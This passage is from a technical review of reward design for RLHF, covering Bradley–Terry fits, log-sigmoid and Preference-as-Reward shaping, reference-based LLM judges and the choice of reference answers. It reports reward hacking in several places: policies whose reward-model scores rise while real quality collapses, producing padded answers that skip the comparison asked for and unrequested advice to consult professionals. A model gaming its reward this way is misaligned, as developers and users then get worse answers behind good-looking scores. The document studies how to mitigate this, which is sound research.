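Training a scalar reward model involves a similar kind of averaging, although nobody chooses the weights deliberately. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model is the one whose scores make people's choices most probable. Munos and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this model gives every answer the correct average win probability against answers sampled in the same way as the training data. Its predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

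For example, suppose the training data contain only the four kinds of comparison in the table of A, B, R1 and R2, with A and B equally common. The table below shows the best-fitting Bradley–Terry predictions for two mixes of references.

| Comparison | True probability | Fit, 50% with R1 | Fit, 90% with R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats R1 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| B beats R1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
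| A beats R2 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| B beats R2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

With equal numbers of comparisons against R1 and R2, the reward model scores B above A, which is the wrong order against R1. When R1 makes up 90% of the comparisons, the model scores A above B, which is the wrong order against R2. The underlying preferences are the same in both fits. Each fit gets A's average win probability right (0.55 in the first and 0.67 in the second), but that average depends on the mix of references.

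Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley–Terry model fails to fit some pair of answers, sampling the same answers in different proportions can change the score differences. They prove this by making one of the two badly fitted answers more common. The old scores then give the wrong average for the other answer, so the best fit has to change.

The policy's answers change during reinforcement learning, so a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the starting model's answers may no longer be the best fit for later ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model that takes both answers as input would learn the correct probability for each pair, however often that pair appeared in training. In practice, data is limited and the fit is imperfect. Munos and colleagues expect such a model to depend less on how the training pairs are sampled, but acknowledge that it can still be inaccurate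 for pairs that resemble few of its training examples.

### Contrastive and log-sigmoid rewards

Researchers used reference scores in rewards before Preference as Reward. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to each question from the starting model, score them and subtract the average score from the candidate's. They don't apply a sigmoid, so the reward has no upper or lower limit. Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score, apply the sigmoid and then take the logarithm.

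With a single reference, the formulas give the following rewards.

| Lead over the reference | Contrastive reward | Log-sigmoid reward | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | −4.02 | 0.018 |
| −2 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.13 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.982 |

The log-sigmoid reward and the win probability both level off above the reference. Below it, the log-sigmoid reward falls almost in a straight line, so it gives a strong incentive to improve poor answers, while the win probability is nearly the same for an answer 4 points behind as for one 6 points behind.

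Wang and colleagues derive the logarithm from their training goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want the trained policy to write answers as the starting model would if it produced only good ones. That policy's probabilities come from multiplying each answer's original probability by its chance of being good, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. Training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, at a penalty weight of 1, multiplies the original probability by the exponential of the reward before rescaling. The reward therefore has to be the logarithm of the win probability for training to produce the desired policy.

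The effect is easiest to see for very good answers. If the starting model writes two answers equally often, and their win probabilities are 0.99 and 0.999, training on raw scores makes the second answer about 10 times as likely as the first, although a person would barely notice a difference. The log-sigmoid reward and the plain win probability each make it about 1.01 times as likely. But if the win probabilities are 0.01 and 0.10, the log-sigmoid reward makes the better answer 10 times as likely as the other, whereas the plain win probability makes it only 1.09 times as likely.

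Wang and colleagues tested their reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, they set the reference score to an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to the same question. The log-sigmoid reward beat the raw score at every distance from the starting model, according to two different evaluators. The raw score had also encouraged the model to write everything as a list and to tell users to consult a professional, and the log-sigmoid reward reduced both habits.

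The improvement required both subtracting the reference score and applying the log-sigmoid. Subtraction alone brought no improvement, and the log-sigmoid alone made the results worse. Subtraction alone didn't help because it lowers the reward of every answer to a given question by the same amount, and the best policy is invariant to such shifts.

This is compatible with the gains reported for contrastive rewards, which use subtraction alone. Subtraction leaves the best policy unchanged but can reduce noise in training, which may help PPO get closer to that policy in a limited number of steps. Shen, Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama 7B, and on helpfulness questions their method won 58% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 35%. GPT-4 decided the cases where its verdict was clear and consistent, and three people voted on the rest.

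### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the win probability itself. Their method, Preference as Reward, samples M reference answers from the starting model, scores them with a scalar reward model and averages the candidate's win probabilities:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(s(y) - s(r_m)\big).$$

The design follows two principles. First, the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards destabilize the critic (PPO's reward-predicting network) and so distort the policy's updates. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because high scores are more open to reward hacking than low ones. A sigmoid centred on the reference satisfies both. At the start of training, the policy writes the same kind of answers as the reference model, so most candidates have a lead near 0,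 where the sigmoid is steepest.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards that the critic has to predict. With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much. A simpler argument gives a tighter one. The policy receives the win probability only once, at the end of the answer, and a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. (This leaves out the small penalty for moving away from the starting model.)

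The researchers tested the principles by varying one feature at a time. Lowering the cap on the raw reward reduced reward hacking, as did strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. S-shaped functions gave higher win rates when centred on the reference. With a steep curve shifted to the right, which starts nearly flat and then rises abruptly, the model learned slowly at first and showed reward hacking later.

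The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO and about 33,000 training examples. The reward model agreed with the preference labels on roughly 70% of test pairs. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each trained policy's answers with the starting model's on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. The win rates below include the benchmark's statistical correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% means the trained policy did as well as the starting model.

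| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | 70.81% | 1.3 |
| Min–max scaling | 66.98% | 1.3 |
| Average of several reward models | 60.67% | 1.2 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.56% | 1.7 |
| Raw reward | 0.10% | 2.2 |
| Reward clipped to a moving range | 0.00% | 3.4 |

As the policy trained on the raw reward, its score from the reward model kept rising while its win rate fell. When a user asked one model trained this way to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised the beaches and resorts at length without making the comparison.

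Min–max scaling maps the lowest reward seen so far to 0 and the highest to 1, without using a reference. It recovers most of the loss, so much of the benefit probably comes from the fixed range rather than the comparison. Clipping also limits rewards but failed, probably because its limits rise with the running average of the rewards. The gap of about 4 points between Preference as Reward and min–max scaling would be weak evidence by itself. In the second pass through the data, the win rate for min–max scaling declined while that for Preference as Reward stayed high, which strengthens the evidence.

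The 0.10% figure also overstates what a careful developer would lose by using raw rewards. It was measured at the end of the first pass, well after the policy had begun to deteriorate, and a developer checking win rates would have stopped earlier. Fu and colleagues say their method has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main advantage is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

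The researchers used ten references per question by default, but one was enough, since runs with between one and ten had similar reward and win-rate curves. Applying the sigmoid without any reference worked much worse than using one, as expected if the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. A developer can therefore score a single reference per question beforehand, which takes almost no compute. The finding that one reference is enough applies to references from the starting model and to a scalar reward model, for which changing the reference never reorders the candidates.

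The experiment also compared the reward model's win probabilities with DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The verdicts became more favorable as the win probability rose to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. A rise from 0.85 to 0.95 is therefore poor evidence that the answers have improved, and the sigmoid limits how much reward the policy can gain from it.

### Smaller gains under GRPO

Fu and colleagues then compared Preference as Reward with raw rewards on four base models, using another set of conversations and GPT-5-nano as the evaluator. Two of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-5-nano's comparisons and agreed with it about 75% of the time, while they agreed with each other 78% of the time. Under PPO, raw rewards eventually damaged both Gemma2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, while Preference as Reward kept training stable. Qwen3-4B improved gradually with either reward.

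Under GRPO the gains were smaller and less consistent. The two rewards gave similar results on both Gemma2 models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw rewards, but only to about 0.62 with Preference as Reward. For Qwen3-4B, raw rewards ended slightly higher, at 0.84 against 0.81. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model, reached 0.74 on the Llama model, higher than GRPO with either reward.

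Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is probably another reason. Suppose three rollouts lead the reference by 4, 6 and 8 points. Their win probabilities are 0.982, 0.998 and 0.9997, so the sigmoid nearly removes the differences. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them again, giving advantages of −1.41, 0.57 and 0.84. Raw scores normalized the same way would give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid still brings the two best rollouts closer together, but it no longer shrinks the whole update when every answer is far ahead of the reference.

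### What separate scores leave untested

The reward model in these experiments scores the candidate and the reference separately, so an error that the reference contains and the candidate avoids can affect the comparison only through those two scores. The model also can't produce a reversal like the one with A and B, because the candidate with the higher score gets the higher reward however many references are averaged over. The results support a bounded reward centred on a reference, but they don't show whether a judge grades better when it is given both answers together.

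The references were also ordinary samples from the starting model, and the tasks were conversations. If the reference were a ground-truth answer, most early rollouts might score far below it, where the sigmoid is flat. Fu and colleagues leave reasoning tasks to future work. A direct test of whether reading both answers together helps would keep the references, the sigmoid and the training algorithm the same, and replace only the scalar model with a judge that reads both answers. Echo-N1's comparison of a scalar and a generative judge comes closer to this.

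Munos and colleagues trained summarization models using a preference model that reads both answers together. One policy was rewarded by its probability of beating fresh samples from the fixed starting model. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it beat the starting model 94% of the time but won only 15% of comparisons with a policy trained on a conventional scalar reward. A policy trained instead against a blend of itself and the starting model won up to 60% of comparisons with the scalar-reward policy. Munos and colleagues caution that the pairwise and scalar runs used different reward models and that they did not tune each method separately, so neither the 15% nor the 60% isolates the effect of reading the answers together.

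## Comparison with a reference or an absolute score

A developer who switches from absolute scoring to reference comparison shows the judge a reference answer and also asks it to pick the better of two answers instead of rating one. The developer could make either change alone, by having the judge rate a single candidate with a reference at hand or compare two candidates without a reference. When the new judge does better than the old one, the improvement could come from either change.

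### Four combinations

| | Judge sees no reference | Judge sees a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Rates one answer | Absolute scoring | Correctness check, or a score guided by the reference |
| Compares two answers | Candidate against candidate | Candidate against the reference, or candidate against candidate with the reference as an aid |

The bottom right cell contains two methods. In one, the judge compares a candidate with the reference, which gives the win probability discussed here. In the other, the judge compares two candidates with each other and uses the reference only as an aid in picking the better one.

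Suppose the reference is a competent condolence letter and one candidate is a moving one. If the reference is the opponent, the moving letter should get a win probability above 0.5. If the reference is instead an aid that shows the judge what a good letter looks like, the moving letter may lose to a blander candidate that resembles the reference more closely, though the aid also gives the judge extra information about both candidates.

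### What the reference adds and what comparing adds

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all four cells, with the reference used as an aid in the bottom right one. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged 1,385 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The pairs came from five datasets covering instruction following, conversation, summarization and tasks such as extraction and rewriting. GPT-4o wrote the references. In the pairwise tests, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the accuracies are averages over the two orders.

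The pairwise prompt that worked best, RefEval, describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It tells the judge to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each candidate matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. For single-answer scoring, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the judge's choice. The following figures show how often, on average, the 11 judges agreed with people.

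| | No reference | With a reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 67.8% | 73.6% | 5.8 |
| Two answers together | 72.3% | 79.1% | 6.8 |
| Difference | 4.5 | 5.5 | |

A judge improves about as much from being given a reference answer as from making comparisons, and each change still helps when the other is already in place.

Some of the gain in the bottom row comes from better instructions, because RefEval is more detailed than the baseline prompt, which scored 72.3%. Shi and colleagues' detailed prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so the reference accounts for about 5.4 of the 6.8 points. Instructions on how to use the reference matter just as much. Judges given GPT-4o's reference with little guidance reached only 74.0%.

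The benefit of comparing may be smaller than it looks, because a five-point scale produces many ties. If both answers get a 4, the scores don't show which is better, and counting such ties as errors would lower the accuracy of single scores even when the judge can partly distinguish the answers. The pairwise averages have 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way, but the single-answer averages are reported without intervals.

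Comparing answers can also make judges less accurate. One of the datasets, LLMBar-Adversarial, contains pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, with an engaging tone or neat formatting for example, but departs from the instruction. Without a reference, the judges were right 65.0% of the time when they scored the answers separately and 61.7% when they compared them. This may be because a plain, correct answer looks worse next to a polished one. With a reference, comparing was more accurate, at 74.9% against 71.7% for separate scoring.

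Weak judges gained the most. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 47.0% with the baseline pairwise prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with references it wrote itself, its accuracy rose only from 86.9% to 87.6%. This makes sense if the reference helps mainly by supplying knowledge the judge lacks.

Comparing, however, seems to help strong judges as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 80.0% when they scored answers separately without a reference, about 7 points below GPT-4o's pairwise result. (The first figure averages two models and the second covers only one, so the difference is approximate.)

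Shi and colleagues also tested whether better references would help strong judges. An expert rewrote 23 of the references for LLMBar-Adversarial, and GPT-4o's accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. But the researchers had picked those 23 questions because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, so the new references were unlikely to lower its score. GPT-4.1 and two open models also improved, by about 2 points each. Their gains are somewhat better evidence because the questions weren't selected based on those models' errors.

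Another prompt, RefMatch, tells the judge to pick the candidate more similar to the reference. It raised the open judges' average accuracy to 77.7% but lowered GPT-4o's to 84.6%, below its result without a reference. Similarity to one good answer is a poor substitute for the judgment of a model that can assess quality itself.

### From better judgments to better policies

Training with a more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, first on reference answers written by DeepSeek-V3 and then with Direct Preference Optimization. In the second stage, each model wrote five answers to every question, compared all ten pairs itself, and was trained to prefer the best answer to the worst. The researchers ran this stage with and without reference answers in the judging prompt.

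| Policy and benchmark | Judging without references | Judging with references |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 67.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 53.8 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 65.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arena-Hard | 71.8 | 74.1 |

The references helped in all four cases, although the last gain is within the margin of error, which is about 2 points on each score. Both models improved substantially on coding and mathematics, but the Qwen model gained less on creative tasks. Replacing the judge with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and word pairs an answer shares with the reference, gave the Llama model only 56.4 on AlpacaEval and 52.1 on Arena-Hard. The reference is therefore much more useful with a language-model judge than with word matching.

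*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports a different outcome. Researchers from Meta and two universities trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. A judge graded one solution at a time, with or without the ground-truth answer. The averages below cover five mathematics competitions, on which the untrained policy scored 35.2%.

| Judge | Without the ground-truth answer | With the ground-truth answer |
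|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% | 43.2% |

Seeing the ground-truth answer made the prompted 32B judge 16% more accurate on held-out solutions and the trained 32B judge 10% more accurate, but it didn't improve the policies trained with these judges. It improved the policy only with the 1.7B judge, which was no stronger than the policy it graded. One possible reason is that the large judge's remaining errors were scattered, so they largely canceled out over many rollouts.

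### One policy trained with four kinds of scoring

The same researchers tested single-answer scoring against three kinds of comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 user requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and used a copy of the model without this training as the judge. The model being trained generated eight answers to each request. In single-answer scoring, the judge scored each answer separately. In pairwise scoring, it compared every pair in both orders and scored both answers from 0 to 10. An answer's reward was its average score. Pivot scoring paired one randomly chosen answer with each of the other seven. In three-way scoring, the judge compared three answers at a time.

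The table gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the scores on two parts of Arena-Hard 2.0. The ranges are the reported error bars, which are available only for Arena-Hard.

| Scoring | Judged for each request | AlpacaEval | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | | 37.5 | 6.4 (5.8–7.1) | 6.9 (5.9–8.0) |
| Single answer | 8 answers | 40.1 | 5.3 (4.6–6.1) | 12.4 (10.8–13.8) |
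| Pivot | 7 pairs, both orders | 41.0 | 6.3 (5.5–7.1) | 13.9 (12.6–15.1) |
| Pairwise | 28 pairs, both orders | 43.9 | 8.5 (7.7–9.3) | 14.7 (13.3–16.5) |
| Three-way | 56 groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 (9.2–11.1) | 13.1 (11.7–14.9) |

All four policies improved a great deal on creative writing, but their error bars overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that comparing is better there. This is surprising, since comparison has the most obvious appeal for creative writing. The clear differences are on hard prompts, where pairwise and three-way scoring beat the other two methods and single-answer scoring did no better than the untrained policy.

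Even on hard prompts, pairwise scoring's advantage may come from using more judgments rather than from comparing answers. Each rollout's reward averages 14 judgments in pairwise scoring but depends on only one in single-answer scoring. A small judge makes noisy judgments, so averaging 14 of them would help even if comparing answers did not. A fairer test would have the judge score each rollout separately 14 times and average the scores.

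Pivot scoring is the closest to reference comparison, because it compares every rollout with the same answer. It requires 14 judgments, compared with 8 for single-answer scoring. It scored slightly better than single-answer scoring in all three columns, but the differences on Arena-Hard are within the error bars. The unadjusted AlpacaEval win rates were 46.2% for single-answer scoring and 42.8% for pivot scoring, which suggests that the policy trained on single-answer scores owed more of its success to longer answers.

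However, the pivot was an ordinary rollout, not a reference chosen for its quality. The rewards were averages of scores from 0 to 10, and the judge was a small model grading its own outputs. A strong judge with a good fixed reference might do considerably better, so the modest result for pivot scoring is weak evidence about that case.

### Rewards that resemble a win probability

Three other rewards also use a reference. Two of them are numbers between 0 and 1, like a win probability, but a value of 0.5 in either one does not mean that the answer has an even chance of beating the reference.

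The soft correctness check replaces the usual 0 or 1 with the judge's probability that the answer is correct. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, give the judge the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the candidate. The judge writes 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} P(1) & \text{if the judge writes 1,} \\ 1 - P(0) & \text{if the judge writes 0.} \end{cases}$$

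Any output other than the two verdicts gets a reward of 0. If the judge divides all its probability between the two verdicts, the reward is P(1) whichever one it writes. If some probability goes elsewhere, the reward depends on the verdict written. With P(1) = 0.70 and P(0) = 0.20, the reward is 0.70 when the judge writes "correct" and 0.80 when it writes "incorrect". Dividing P(1) by the sum of the two probabilities would give 0.78 in both cases. The difference hardly matters for a judge that nearly always follows the format.

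If the reward is the judge's probability that an answer is correct, a candidate identical to the reference should get close to 1, whereas its probability of beating the reference would be 0.5. A clearer or more elegant solution also gets about 1, so this reward doesn't train the policy to improve answers that are already correct. An intermediate value such as 0.6 reflects uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, not the fraction of it that is correct, although a half-right answer may well get such a value.

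Su and colleagues wanted a graded reward because many reference answers have no simple form. In their data, only 60.3% of mathematics problems and 45.4% of questions from a mixture of subjects had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. But a graded reward is not always better than a yes-or-no one. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter policy for how much its wording overlapped with the reference, it averaged 41.7% on mathematics, below the untrained model's 43.4%. A yes-or-no reward for containing the reference answer raised the average to 57.2%.

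RLPR, by Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, needs no judge at all. The policy writes its reasoning and a final answer. The program then removes the final answer, puts the reference in its place, and reads off the probability that the policy assigns to each token of the reference. Good reasoning should make the correct answer more probable. If the reference has n tokens, the reward is

$$r = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p'_i\right),$$

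where p is a token's probability after the reasoning, p′ is its probability without any reasoning, and clipping limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Yu and colleagues average the probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to a single unlikely token. If the probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their mean is 0.54 and their geometric mean is 0.18. Raising the first probability to 0.05 changes the mean only to 0.55, but the geometric mean rises to 0.32.

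Under this formula, a candidate identical to the reference can get different rewards on different questions. If the average probability of the reference is 0.90 after the reasoning and 0.60 without it, the reward is 0.30. On an easy question, the averages might be 0.95 and 0.93, and an equally correct candidate would get 0.02. The formula doesn't use the candidate's own final answer, so two rollouts with the same reasoning get the same reward even if one ends with a wrong number.

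The method works well for questions with short answers. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics, and the model then averaged 53.6% on seven reasoning benchmarks. Training with a rule-based check gave 52.6%, and a similar model trained with a separate verifier model reached 52.0%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead over the rule-based check was larger, 42.3% against 38.5%. But it is hard to see how the method would work for a condolence letter, because the probability of producing one particular letter word for word depends mostly on its phrasing, and a better letter would get no extra reward.

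POLAR, which Dou, Liu and colleagues presented in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (2025), is a trained reward model that reads the question x, the reference r and the candidate y and outputs an unbounded score s(x, r, y). For each reference, training uses a preferred candidate y⁺ and a less preferred one y⁻, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x, r, y^+) - s(x, r, y^-)\big).$$

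In the first stage of training, the reference and the preferred candidate come from the same language model and the other candidate comes from a different one, so the reward model learns to recognize answers that resemble the reference in coming from the same model. A second stage uses human rankings. The formula looks like the Bradley–Terry win probability, but it compares two candidates with each other, not with the reference. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores matter, so a candidate identical to the reference has no fixed score, though it should score higher than most other candidates.

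| Reward | Candidate identical to the reference | Candidate better than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Soft correctness check | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| RLPR | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | No extra reward for a better final answer |
| POLAR | High, but with no fixed value | Not necessarily higher than for a copy |

Only the win probability is designed to reward a candidate for surpassing the reference. The other three treat the reference as a target.

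### Arguments for absolute scores

Absolute scoring needs one judgment per rollout and no reference. This is a strong reason to prefer it to comparing rollouts with one another, but a weak reason to prefer it to reference comparison, which also needs only one judgment per rollout, or two if the judge sees both orders. The only other extra work in reference comparison is obtaining the reference and having the judge read a second answer each time.

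Absolute scores also give partial credit more naturally. Suppose a request has five requirements and the reference meets them all. A judge that counts requirements gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 to candidates that meet one, three and four of them. If each missing requirement lowers the margin by 2, the candidates' win probabilities are 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.12, so the first two get almost the same reward although the second is much better. A reference that meets only three requirements would spread the probabilities out to 0.018, 0.5 and 0.88, but the developer would have to find a reference of suitable quality for every question.

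Another argument for absolute scores is that they are comparable across prompts. An 8 for a poem and an 8 for a business letter are supposed to mean the same thing, while the meaning of a win probability depends on the reference. But judges may not apply the scale evenly. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to write creatively, objects that an "8/10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference. Comparability across prompts also matters less in training than in evaluation, since GRPO only compares rollouts for the same question.

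### Arguments for comparison

The main argument for comparison is that it reveals small differences. Two summaries may both deserve a 4 out of 5, but a judge that reads them side by side can notice that one omits an important condition. Shi and colleagues report higher pairwise accuracies for comparison, which supports this argument. However, the ties between absolute scores are partly due to rounding. If the judge gives a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, the developer can use the average, 4.3, and many of the ties disappear. Comparing win probabilities with averaged scores would be a stricter test than comparing them with whole-number scores.

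A reference also gives the scale a fixed point. The meaning of an 8 can change whenever the developer rewrites the prompt or replaces the judge, but a win probability of 0.5 always means that the judge rates the answer as equal to the reference. The rest of the scale can still shift, so a new judge may give 0.9 where the old one gave 0.7. With either method, rewards bunch together as the policy improves. Absolute scores pile up at 9 and 10, and win probabilities pile up near 1 once the policy nearly always beats the reference.

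Wei and colleagues also expect comparison to reduce reward hacking, including the tendency to reward longer answers. Their training method suggests comparison alone isn't enough. A rollout gets +2 for beating another rollout and −2 for losing. They also subtract up to 5 points if a short piece runs too long or a long one ends too soon, because they had seen policies drift toward both problems.

Their method compares each rollout with a randomly chosen one from the same group, so a mediocre rollout can win by being paired with a poor one while a good rollout loses to the best. Comparing every rollout with a fixed reference removes this luck without requiring comparisons between all pairs.

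### Which question suits which task

For a question with a definite answer, a correctness check is the natural choice, because asking whether the candidate beats the reference would let irrelevant differences in style affect the score. The exception is a dataset with many faulty references, since a correctness check relies on the references being correct.

Absolute scoring suits requests with several separate requirements, which the judge can score one at a time. If a travel plan has to stay within a budget, avoid flights and include a museum, the number of conditions it meets is a useful reward even when the plan is poor. If checking a condition requires knowledge that the judge lacks, the developer should show the judge a reference. The results for small judges suggest that this would help them considerably, while a strong judge may gain little.

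Reference comparison is most useful for creative writing and other open-ended tasks where the developer has a good example. The prompt should present the reference as an answer to beat. An instruction to penalize anything that goes beyond the reference, like the one in RefEval, would teach the policy to imitate the example instead of improving on it. If no good example is available, the judge can compare the policy's rollouts with one another, though this takes more compute. These comparisons rank the rollouts for each request but don't show whether any of them is good.

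## Choosing the reference answer

The reference answer determines how good an answer has to be to earn a win probability of 0.5. It also affects how much the policy can learn, because the rollouts all get nearly the same reward if the reference beats or loses to every one of them.

### Where references come from

| Reference | What a tie means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth answer | The candidate is correct | Early rollouts may nearly always lose |
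| Expert's answer | The candidate is as good as an expert's work | Many questions have no expert answer |
| Stronger model's answer | The candidate matches that model | The reference may contain the model's errors |
| Starting model's answer | Training has brought no improvement | The policy soon beats it |
| Another rollout from the same group | The candidate is as good as another current answer | A weak policy ties as often as a strong one |

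A ground-truth answer helps the judge most, because the judge can check a candidate against a solution it might not have found itself. An expert's answer sets a high standard in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that expert answers are often plentiful and gives highly rated Stack Exchange answers as an example.

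A stronger model can write a reference for any question, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for Echo-N1. This doesn't have to cost much. For *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) spent about $609 on reusable references from four other models and about $54 per training run on the judge. The starting model's own answers are cheaper and give the policy an even chance of winning at the beginning. A rollout from the same group costs nothing extra, because the policy has already written it. Developers can also choose references by task, as ByteDance did when it used ground-truth answers only for reasoning.

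### How difficulty affects learning

Suppose the judge gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and each rollout beats the reference with probability p. The variance of the reward is then p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 when p is 0.95. GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so a group in which every rollout gets the same verdict provides no training signal. The table shows how often this happens in groups of eight if the verdicts are independent.

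| Chance of beating the reference | Variance | Groups with eight equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 16.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92.3% |

A reference that is too strong is just as wasteful: the figures for 0.05 are the same as those for 0.95.

A judge that reports probabilities can still distinguish between rollouts that all win, but the differences shrink according to the same formula, w(1 − w), which is the slope of the sigmoid at a win probability of w. An improvement of 0.1 points in the underlying score raises the win probability by about 0.025 near 0.5, but only by about 0.005 near 0.95. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences again, along with any noise in the judge's probabilities.

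High variance in wins and losses is useful only to the extent that it comes from differences in quality between rollouts. If eight rollouts are identical and each has an even chance of winning, the variance is 0.25 and there is nothing to learn. If half the rollouts have a win probability of 0.7 and half have 0.3, the variance is again 0.25, but only 0.04 of it comes from the difference in quality and the other 0.21 comes from chance.

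A very strong reference also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the judge picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. If half the rollouts are better than the reference, 90% of the wins are deserved. If only 2% are better, rollouts still win 11.6% of the comparisons, but only about 16% of those wins are deserved, so the policy learns mainly from the judge's errors.

### Why a fixed reference becomes too easy

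Suppose the policy starts level with its reference and then improves by 3 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Its win probability rises from 0.5 to 0.95, where further improvement can raise it only slightly. If the developer then switches to a reference that matches the improved policy, the win probability drops back to 0.5, even though the policy hasn't changed. To track progress across the switch, the developer has to keep testing the policy against one fixed reference, even after that reference is no longer useful for training.

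Switching the reference can also disrupt PPO. Its reward-predicting network still predicts 0.95, so an ordinary rollout that now gets 0.5 has an advantage of −0.45. PPO makes such rollouts less probable until the network learns to predict the lower rewards. GRPO avoids this because it recalculates the expected reward for each group, and every rollout in the group is scored against the new reference.

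### A stronger reference after each win

Lei and colleagues spread the switches out by replacing references one instruction at a time. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long texts, using about 3,000 writing instructions. For each instruction, they collected answers from the starting model, Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, then ranked the five by absolute score. The lowest-ranked answer was the first reference. Only after a rollout won did they replace the reference for that instruction with the answer ranked one place higher. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

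A single win, even a fluke, replaces the reference with a stronger one, and the procedure never goes back to a weaker one. But training was too short for this to cause large errors. It lasted about 400 steps with 32 instructions each, or about four rollouts per instruction. Reaching the strongest reference takes four wins, so training probably used few of the strongest references.

That may have been fortunate. In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues kept the references fixed and compared several sources for them. The 7-billion-parameter model they used scored as follows on WritingBench, a test of writing in many genres.

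| Fixed references | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Starting model's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer to each instruction | 82.51 |

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, references that were too hard harmed training far more than references that were too easy. The best references left the model worse than before training. The researchers attribute this to wins being too rare early on, which destabilized learning. Undeserved wins may also have contributed, since their judge agreed with people only 75% of the time. They also report that when the references were the policy's own earlier answers, the policy soon beat them and stopped improving. Its final score was still only 0.18 below the result with Qwen-Plus, less than the variation between repeated evaluations.

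Gradually strengthening the references brought a further gain. The starting model averaged 82.17 across three writing benchmarks. Training raised the average to 83.41 with references of all levels mixed together, 83.83 with a fixed division into easier and harder material, and 84.49 when the model faced a stronger reference after each win. The last two scores varied by 0.54 and 0.37 between evaluations, so the advantage over the fixed division is uncertain. A version trained with GRPO instead of PPO reached 84.51, which suggests that changing references didn't seriously disrupt PPO training here.

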